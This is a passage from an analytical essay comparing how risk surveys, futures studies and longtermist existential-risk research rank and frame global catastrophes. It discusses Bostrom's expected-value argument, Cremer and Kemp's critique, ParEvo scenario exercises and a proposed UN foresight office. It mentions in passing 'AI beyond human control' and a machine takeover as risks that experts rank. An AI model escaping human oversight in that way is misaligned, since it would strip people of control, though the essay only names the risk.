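The two lists are compatible, since a finance minister can reasonably worry about tariffs this year and about failing ecosystems in 2036. But a newspaper that reports only one list can truthfully say that experts rank AI near the bottom or that they rank it in the top five, depending on the list. Cyber insecurity is much steadier, at sixth and eighth, probably because attacks are constant and few people expect them to stop. Infectious diseases are low on both lists.

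Even the longer horizon, ten years, is short by the standards of existential risk studies. A pandemic or a cyberattack could happen in that time, but most of the effects of today's emissions will come later. None of the three surveys extends to the end of the century, the usual date in forecasts of extinction.

### Whose harm, and who is asked

Respondents can also disagree about how harmful a risk is, because the Forum tells them to consider the effects on populations, the economy and the environment but does not say how to weigh them. A trade war that costs trillions and kills few people could get the same score as an epidemic that kills many and costs far less. A company that depends on trade might well score the trade war higher.

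A risk's rank can depend on who is surveyed. AXA's experts ranked pandemics sixth in Asia, the Pacific and the Middle East, seventh in the Americas and ninth in Africa, but pandemics missed the worldwide top ten. Nearly half of the experts were in Europe, the only region where pandemics were not in the top ten. African experts ranked cybersecurity first and AI second, ahead of climate change, but there were only 128 of them. Among the general public, women ranked pandemics third.

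The scoring method also matters, because the same opinions can put AI ahead of pandemics in AXA's survey and behind them in the Forum's. Suppose ten people each consider pandemics the sixth-worst risk. Under AXA's system, pandemics get no points, because only the first five choices count. If four of the ten put AI first and the other six leave it out of their top five, AI gets 20 points. Under the Forum's system, all ten might give pandemics a 5, while four give AI a 7 and the other six give it a 1, for an average of 3.4.

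Ranks also exaggerate small differences. In the UN's 2024 survey, biological risks ranked six places above AI but scored only 1.3 points higher (32.3 against 31.0). The gap between the highest and lowest scores of all 28 risks was more than ten times as large. A slightly different group of respondents could easily have changed the order in the middle of the list.

### What was on the form

Respondents mostly rank risks from a list the organisers provide. AXA's experts could not choose disinformation in 2025 because it was not on their list, although the Forum's respondents ranked it second on their two-year list. The Forum splits the effects of climate change into two entries, extreme weather and change to Earth systems, which ended up 20 places apart on the two-year list. The UN's entry is "climate change inaction", so its respondents may be judging governments as well as climate change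 itself.

Organisers also change the list from one year to the next. AXA cut its list from 25 risks to 20 in 2026. *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années ?* (2026), an article in the French magazine L'ADN, advises caution about changes in rank because AXA revised both the list and the panel that year. The 2025 list had separate entries for disruptive technologies, the ethics of technology, and smart and autonomous systems. If AXA removed or merged any of these, some respondents who would have chosen them may have chosen AI instead. However, AI also rose from seventh to second among the public, which fits a real increase in concern, although the public saw a new list too.

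Broad survey labels hide what respondents fear. In 2025 the Forum renamed "cyber espionage and warfare" as "cyber insecurity", which covers any kind of attack, so its sixth place is weak evidence of concern about terrorism. Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026) reports that those who chose AI in AXA's 2026 survey were most often concerned about human rights, bias and the misuse of data, followed by jobs and by decisions that nobody can explain. AI leads both this survey and the rankings by probability of extinction, but for different reasons, as these respondents were not mainly worried about a machine takeover.

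### Recent news

AXA's experts ranked pandemics first in 2020, but by 2025 the risk was no longer in their top ten. In the UN survey, pandemics and biological risks lost more importance between 2024 and 2026 than any other risk on the list. The United Nations says attention has shifted in the six years since COVID-19. The danger itself has probably changed much less, because a new flu virus is no less likely to appear when people pay less attention to pandemics. Similarly, the Forum's respondents moved geoeconomic confrontation up eight places after a year of uncertainty about trade policy.

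allAfrica reports a warning from the UN survey's authors that environmental risks which slip down the list may have become less visible without becoming less dangerous, and that issues with less attention often lose funding. If governments followed such rankings closely, they would spend most on pandemic preparation just after a pandemic and cut it as memories faded.

News does not explain every change, though. Infobae notes that AXA collected answers in May and June 2026, during heatwaves in western Europe and amid fears about Ebola and hantavirus. Yet pandemics stayed out of the experts' top ten, and climate change lost first place. The July break-in at Hugging Face cannot explain AI's rise either, because the survey had closed on 24 June.

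### Do futurists rank risks differently?

The six exercises give little evidence that futurists and business people rank the same risks differently. Only one of the three foresight lists, from Policy Horizons, is ranked. It put disinformation first and ecosystem collapse second, while the Forum's respondents put disinformation fourth and ecosystem collapse second over a ten-year horizon. Two matching entries are too few to show that the groups agree in general, but they are not evidence that the groups disagree.

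The Forum's survey comes closer to a proper test, because people from different professions filled in the same form. Business people, academics, officials and members of civil society all put geoeconomic confrontation and disinformation among the main risks over two years, and environmental risks led in every group over ten years. The groups differed in some ways. Governments and companies, for instance, worried more than others about an economic downturn. But profession seems to matter less than the survey form and the time horizon. The test is limited because all respondents came from the Forum's own network and the Forum does not report futurists as a separate group.

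The lists themselves differ more clearly. The Joint Research Centre lists AI that surpasses human capabilities as a risk, the fifth disruption in the chart for Policy Horizons is that billionaires run the world, and the Millennium Project includes weapons of mass destruction that many people could make. The big surveys would cover these under headings such as AI, inequality and weapons. Surveys need broad headings that stay the same so that results can be compared from year to year. Foresight analysts look for changes that others have missed, so they have more reason to describe a specific event. Such an event is easier to imagine and plan for, but harder to compare with a heading like "cyber insecurity".

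According to the World Academy's summary, the Joint Research Centre also singles out environmental degradation, biodiversity loss and AI beyond human control as "potentially existential". The three big surveys have no such category. The World Economic Forum cites the "existential nature" of environmental risks to explain why they rank highest over a ten-year horizon, but its questionnaire asked only about severity. A respondent could give extreme weather a 7 because it will ruin many farmers, without thinking that humanity might not recover.

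### Asking people about extinction

Tonn asked almost 600 people directly about human extinction in a web survey. He reported the results in "Beliefs about human extinction", in the 2009 issue of *Futures* that he and MacGregor introduced. Forty-five per cent believed that humans would become extinct. Many of them thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, and others thought it would take 5,000 years or more.

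The question had no deadline, so a person who expects extinction only in the very distant future could say yes and still think the danger this century is tiny. Tonn also found that secular people were more likely than Protestants to expect extinction, and that the expectation was more common among people who thought humans had little control over their future. These answers seem to reflect people's general outlook more than any view about pathogens or machines, so the survey is better evidence about images of the future than about the size of the risk.

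The dates also help explain why extinction has so little influence on the annual rankings. Someone who expects humanity to die out in 800 years has no reason to mention it in a survey about the next ten, and could rank inflation first without contradicting themselves.

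## How the futures framing differs from that of other risk communities

Futures studies differs from other communities that deal with catastrophe on five points: time horizon, what is at stake, the unit of analysis (the thing a researcher compares or counts), the use of probability, and who decides. Time horizons, for example, vary widely, since ten years is long for an insurance company but almost nothing for a philosopher who counts the people of the next million years. It is useful to compare futures studies with longtermist existential risk research, security agencies, insurers, and specialists in disaster risk reduction, who try to make disasters rarer and less harmful.

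Risk communities ask different questions about a severe flu pandemic. An insurer wants to know how many claims it would have to pay on its current policies. A security agency asks whether somebody released the virus on purpose, and whether the armed forces could still function. A disaster specialist looks for districts with crowded housing and no clinic. A longtermist asks whether the disease could kill everyone or leave survivors who never recover. A futurist might ask a town's residents to imagine several ways of living after the pandemic and say which they would want.

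### Five points of comparison

The table gives each community's usual practice, though all of them have exceptions.

| Community | What is at stake | Time horizon | Unit of analysis | Use of probability | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures studies | The kind of society people will live in | Usually 10 to 50 years | Several alternative futures | Secondary | Ideally the people affected, often the client |
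| Longtermist existential risk research | Humanity's whole future | Dangers this century, value over millions of years | Mostly single hazards | Central, often based on judgement | Governments and funders, on researchers' advice |
| Disaster risk reduction | Lives, homes and livelihoods | Years to a few decades | A community and its weaknesses | Used where records are good | Governments, with local people |
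| Security agencies | The state and its citizens | Mostly under five years | An adversary or an emergency | Broad bands of likelihood | Ministers and officials, often in secret |
| Insurers | Insured losses and the company's survival | Usually one year | A policy or a portfolio | Central, based on data and models | Managers and regulators |

Insurers have little reason to consider human extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim. European Union rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Ord's estimate of existential risk, 1 in 6 over a century, is about 1 in 550 a year if the risk stays constant, so an insurer could follow the rules without ever considering extinction.

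In security planning, the British officials who compile the National Risk Register estimate the chance of an attack over two years and of an accident or natural disaster over five. They describe a "reasonable worst case" for each risk, which leaves out versions they consider too unlikely to plan for. This is sensible for deciding how many ambulances to buy, but it probably excludes the kind of pandemic that could end civilisation. Security agencies sometimes look further ahead, as American intelligence analysts did in *Global Trends*, a series of long-range reports published between 1997 and 2021.

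Disaster specialists probably agree most with futurists about who should decide. The Sendai Framework, which UN members adopted in 2015 to guide disaster policy until 2030, calls on governments to involve local people in their plans. But in a town that floods, a disaster specialist begins with the houses that flooded last time, while a futurist might begin by asking residents whether they want the town to be there in 2060.

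Longtermists and futurists look furthest ahead. Longtermists treat the size of the distant future as a reason to act on certain dangers now, whereas futurists want to compare several possibilities before acting because that future is still open.

### Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first

Bostrom's argument for giving existential risk priority over other problems has four premises:

1. The future could contain vastly more people than are alive today.
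2. Their lives would matter as much as ours, and it would be a great loss if they never existed.
3. Under uncertainty, we should choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability.
4. We can do things now that make the loss of that future less likely.

If all four are true, even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than almost any other good deed. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate by Jason Matheny of 10^16 future people, assuming humanity never leaves the Earth. A programme that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive.

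Bostrom's own figures are far larger because they include digital minds spread across space. As Cremer and Kemp quote him, he gives a 1 per cent chance to a future with 10^54 people, and values a cut in risk of "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. The quoted figures multiply to 10^54 × 0.01 × 10^-20, or 10^32, so the stated result is a trillion times too small. Correcting it doesn't change the conclusion, because with a future that large, hardly any other number in the argument affects the outcome.

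The philosopher David Thorstad objects that the future may be much shorter than this. If a 1 in 6 risk recurred every century, humanity could expect to survive about five more. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to six, a gain of one century's worth of lives, which is far fewer than 10^16. Longtermists answer that the danger may fall to almost nothing once humanity has learned to control its most dangerous technologies, a condition Ord calls "existential security". They do not need to be sure of this, because even a 1 per cent chance of reaching Matheny's 10^16 people would make the one-in-a-million cut in risk worth 100 million lives.

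Other critics deny that people who never exist lose anything. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future births. They also cite a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results, though they accept that a survey cannot settle the matter. A longtermist could give each future life a thousandth of the weight of a present one and still reach an enormous total, but the argument fails if the right weight is zero.

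The rule about expected value leads to Pascal's mugging. A stranger claiming to be a wizard offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but the reward is so large that, under the rule, even a tiny chance of it justifies handing over the wallet. Defenders of Bostrom's argument say that existential risks are different because their probabilities are not tiny, and they usually give AI as the example. Cremer and Kemp reply that this solves the problem only for AI, and only for those who trust the estimates. They suggest ignoring risks below some threshold of plausibility, though they add that there are good reasons to defend the rule as it stands. A threshold seems sensible to me, but people who disagree about AI would want to set it in different places.

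I think the weakest premise is that we can reduce the risk, because a well-meant programme could also increase it. For example, research on making advanced AI safe might encourage companies to build it sooner. The enormous size of the future multiplies a small chance of doing harm as well as a small chance of success, so it doesn't help someone who doesn't know which chance is larger.

Many programmes do not need this argument, because the lives they would save among people now living would justify their cost. The argument matters mainly when money could either save many people today or slightly reduce a speculative danger. Bostrom fairly clearly prefers reducing the danger, and warns against "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

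### The case for exploring several futures

Futures scholars rarely set out their case as a list of premises. Put together from writers such as Helmer, Polak and Dator, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The future is open, and several very different futures could still come about.
2. People's images of the future influence what they do, and so help to decide which future arrives.
3. A single forecast hides the alternatives and may lead people to act as if there were none.
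4. People should therefore explore several futures and choose which to work towards.

Cremer and Kemp find a good deal of technological determinism in existential risk studies, including Bostrom's conjecture that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic technology unless development stops altogether. If that is right, a scenario in which nobody ever builds a superintelligence is mostly wishful thinking. They offer weather warfare as a counterexample. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a convention introduced in 1976 to ban such methods seems to have ended most of the research. The example shows that governments can give up a technology, but changing the weather had not won wars or made money, so it was easier to give up than AI would be.

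The claim that images of the future affect what people do is plainly true of some things, such as bank runs. It is much harder to show that an image changes what a society does over fifty years, because so many other things change as well. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, so someone could agree that images matter and still not know which ones to spread. A picture of a drowned city, for example, might persuade one resident to vote for a sea wall and another to sell their home and leave.

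Critics also object that a set of scenarios gives no priorities. Futurists usually answer that planners can look for measures that help in most scenarios. A government with four scenarios might have enough money for either a flood barrier, which helps in one, or grain stores, which help in the other three. By that test, the grain stores look better. But if the flood has a 90 per cent chance and the other three share the remaining 10 per cent, the government should probably build the barrier. A futurist who refuses to estimate probabilities in effect treats the four scenarios as equally likely.

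A set of scenarios is also hard to prove wrong, since four sufficiently different futures will cover almost anything that happens. The best answer is to test whether the exercise improved people's decisions, as researchers might test a training course. Futurists have done little of this, and *Enabling the Participatory Exploration of Alternative Futures With ParEvo* (Davies, Beard and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that evaluating results is a weakness of futures research. Existential risk scholars are not much better placed, because nobody can check a 1 in 6 estimate for this century until the century is over, and even then a single outcome would prove little.

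People may also be unable to bring about the future they choose. The residents of a low-lying island can agree on the society they want in 2050, but the sea level will depend mostly on larger countries' emissions. A workshop could still be worthwhile for deciding how to adapt or whom to lobby, but those decisions give residents less control over their future than the word "choose" suggests.

### Cremer and Kemp on the "techno-utopian approach"

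The best-known criticism of longtermist existential risk research came from inside the field. When Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp circulated their paper in 2021, Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Ord worked, and Kemp was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs: that it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond the human (transhumanism), that we should maximise the sum of well-being, whoever has it (total utilitarianism), and that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever is expected to have the best effect on the very long run (strong longtermism).

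They argue that few people hold all three beliefs, and that those who do are not typical of humanity. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent were male and the median age was in the early thirties. Most people in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. Its money comes from an equally small group. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by billionaires, had given 196 million dollars to work on risks from AI and 99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

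Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular view may be correct, but they think it is risky to let one small group's values guide decisions for everybody. Their main worry is what they call response risk, the danger that an attempt to prevent a catastrophe will itself do serious harm. Governments have often used a threat to justify emergency powers and then kept them. Fear of a sudden nuclear war, for example, led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch its missiles. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the size of the disaster. Bad government may partly explain this result, since rulers who readily use such powers may also run poor hospitals.

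Cremer and Kemp's most striking example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could by default destroy civilisation. One safeguard he describes is a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear so that officials could send police or drones to stop a suspect. Bostrom's defenders can point out that he is describing what a very dangerous world would require. Cremer and Kemp answer that his paper lists real-time worldwide surveillance in a box of policy implications, and that an aspiring autocrat could ignore the conditions attached.

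Defenders can also say that hardly anyone holds all three techno-utopian beliefs. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge this and call the techno-utopian approach an ideal type, a simplified model that real authors fit to different degrees. The method is reasonable, but it makes their criticism hard to answer, because any scholar who rejects one of the beliefs can be treated as an exception without changing the model. Their complaint that the field rarely asks how to stop dangerous technologies is also out of date, since by September 2026 even the heads of AI companies were calling for a slower pace.

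They propose two main remedies. The first is to separate the science of catastrophe and extinction from the ethics of whether extinction is bad and what a good society looks like. This would help readers see where a researcher's values enter, though the separation can't be complete, because choosing which disaster to study is already a value judgement. The second is to put policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would bear the risks. They support this by citing a computer model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups solve problems better than groups of the best individual solvers.

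The case for citizens' assemblies is good, but that model adds little support to it. In the model, everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution, while disputes about the long-term future are largely about what counts as better. Future generations also can't attend an assembly. Cremer and Kemp note that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and that many experts consider the public far too cautious about nuclear power. Where that caution kept coal plants running, it probably caused deaths. I would still rather have an assembly consider a proposal for worldwide surveillance than leave it to the people who would run the system.

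### Genocide, colonialism and the future of "humanity"

*Calamity Theory*, by Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, criticises the same literature from a humanities perspective. It accuses Bostrom of being callous about genocide. As a criticism of his grid, this is partly unfair, because the grid sorts disasters but does not rank them by how much effort they deserve.

But the priority argument produces a ranking. If 10^16 people could live in the future, preventing the murder of a million people is worth no more than cutting the chance of extinction by one in ten billion. Longtermists can say, usually correctly, that the choice hardly ever arises, because courts and treaties that restrain violent governments also make a world war less likely. When it does arise, they must either accept the result or admit that expected value has limits, and I think they should admit the limits.

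The criticism about colonialism concerns who counts as "humanity". A scholar who treats the end of civilisation as unprecedented takes the point of view of the societies that survived, not that of the Indigenous peoples Kyle Whyte writes about. This doesn't make extinction a colonial concern, since it would also kill the descendants of the colonised. Settling an empty planet is also unlike taking land from the people who live on it. The criticism is stronger when applied to who makes the plans, and on that point it supports Cremer and Kemp.

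Futures studies has faced the same charge. In the journal *Futures* in 1993, Sardar accused the field itself of colonising the future, a complaint like Jungk's. Still, the futures framing can more easily accommodate people who do not want the present order to last. For example, Dator could publish work presenting a collapse in Hawaii as a new beginning, whereas an analyst of existential risk would probably count it only as a loss.

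### Shared journals and a shared tool

These differences are smaller in practice, because the two fields share journals, methods and people. Much existential risk research appeared in futures journals, including work that Cremer and Kemp want more of. The two alternative frameworks they single out, by Avin and colleagues and by Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues, both appeared in *Futures* in 2018. Neither had much influence at first. By May 2021 the paper by Liu and colleagues had 24 citations, while Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had a combined 1,046. Bostrom's papers had been out much longer, but that explains only part of the gap.

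Cambridge researchers have also borrowed futures methods. An article on one such method, *ParEvo*, credits futures studies with paying attention to a range of possible futures instead of a single perspective. Rick Davies, a consultant who evaluates aid programmes, designed ParEvo as an online way for groups to write scenarios, and he modelled it on evolution:

1. A facilitator writes an opening paragraph, like the start of a novel.
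2. Each participant anonymously writes a second paragraph, without seeing what the others are writing.
3. Everyone reads all the versions, chooses one and adds the next paragraph to it.
4. The group repeats this for several rounds. Paragraphs that nobody continues die out, while popular ones branch.
5. At the end, participants say which surviving stories they find most and least likely, and most and least desirable.

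Delphi surveys tend to move participants toward agreement, whereas ParEvo is meant to keep their views different for longer so that the group produces a wider variety of futures.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk ran two exercises in 2021 and 2022, each with eight rounds. In one, 11 international experts wrote about how the world might manage or mismanage the risks of biotechnology research over four years, according to CEDIL's *The collaborative exploration of alternative futures*. The other, with up to ten participants, was about the future of existential risk studies.

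Davies and colleagues report that participants made more than 90 per cent of the expected contributions in both exercises. Four of the original storylines survived to the last round of the first exercise, but only two did in the second. The surviving stories in the first were also further apart on the tree. Davies and colleagues still describe the second exercise as slightly more exploratory, which seems to contradict their own measure. In both exercises, some participants picked a story as the most likely or most desirable future while others picked the same story as the least. A Delphi report that gave only the average would have hidden this disagreement. The comparison does not show whether anyone made better decisions afterwards.

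In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) report the exercise about the field itself. They believe it was the first time the global risk community had used the methods it recommends to others on its own future. One main theme of the stories was conflict and rapprochement, and they conclude that the field needs ways to resolve its disputes. They also recommend more planning for how research on global risk might affect the risk itself, which is close to Cremer and Kemp's concern about response risk. Kemp is also an author of the 2023 paper.

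### The proposed UN Office on Strategic Threats

Three researchers from the same Cambridge centre, Shahar Avin, SJ Beard and Clarissa Rios Rojas, signed the futurists' open letter to UN Secretary-General António Guterres in September 2021. The Millennium Project's list of signatories also includes the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and former presidents of Chile and Costa Rica.

The signatories asked Guterres only to support a General Assembly resolution that would have the UN Secretariat study whether an Office on Strategic Threats was feasible. The office would identify and monitor long-term threats to humanity and coordinate research on them, and the signatories thought the UN could pay for it by moving existing resources. In The Millennium Project's press release *200 Leaders Call for New UN Office to Coordinate Global Research* (2021), Jerome Glenn argued that one office should focus solely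 on humanity's long-term future because immediate crises always seem to push that concern aside.

Existential risk scholars had considered something similar earlier, in a Future of Humanity Institute report (2017) with a section on a "UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction". In this case the two communities wanted much the same thing. A central office of experts that watches for threats looks more like a security agency than one of Dator's workshops, and neither proposal left much of the choice to ordinary people.

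The futurists also changed their list of threats during the campaign. The Millennium Project's memo of April 2021 included "catastrophic global warming". By September, the press release had replaced this with huge releases of poisonous hydrogen sulphide from oceans that have lost oxygen because of warming. Extreme warming could also kill people in other, more familiar ways.

Guterres responded by asking Glenn to meet Ayaka Suzuki, who directed strategic planning in his office, and the staff responsible for *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the future of international cooperation. The report promised a regular Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report and called for more work on defining existential risks. In The Millennium Project's *Updates on the Open Letter to the UN Secretary-General* (2022), Glenn told the signatories that "the thrust" of the proposed office was now in the UN report.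 This description was generous, because a regular report falls short of an office. *Our Common Agenda* also came out on 10 September, eight days after the futurists delivered their letter, so the letter is very unlikely to have influenced it. Toby Ord, by contrast, had contributed to the report as an outside expert.

The futurists did get a say in how the UN might carry out the plan. Mindplex's *The United Nations and our uncertain future* (2023), by a participant, describes a Real-Time Delphi in which 189 people from 54 countries assessed five of the report's proposals:

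- a Summit of the Future
- a UN Futures Lab
- regular reports on foresight and global risk
- a special envoy for future generations
- a new role for the UN Trusteeship Council, which once supervised territories on their way to independence

More than half of the panel rated the lab the most important of the five plans for improving global foresight. Glenn thought the five together could be the greatest advance in the history of futures research. The panel's enthusiasm is weak evidence that the plans were good, because most respondents were futurists and the UN was proposing to employ more futurists.

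The UN held the summit in 2024 and has set up a Futures Lab. I know of no public evidence that it carried out the feasibility study or created the office. The Millennium Project has since put much of its effort into AI, including the UN panel on AGI that Glenn chaired.

Some of the futures framing reached the UN's work on risk. The *UN Global Risk Report 2024* has four scenarios (Breakdown, Status Quo, Progress and Breakthrough), and the UN's *Foresight Scenario Building Methodology* credits the approach to Dator. But Dator refuses to call any of his four futures good or bad, whereas the UN's run from worst to best according to how well countries act together, much like Halal and Marien's. Each UN scenario also has a different disaster: cascading natural hazards in Breakdown, a disinformation attack in Status Quo, a pandemic in Progress and a cyberattack in Breakthrough. A reader therefore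 can't tell whether Breakthrough turns out best because its governments cooperate more, or because a cyberattack is easier to recover from than a chain of floods and droughts.
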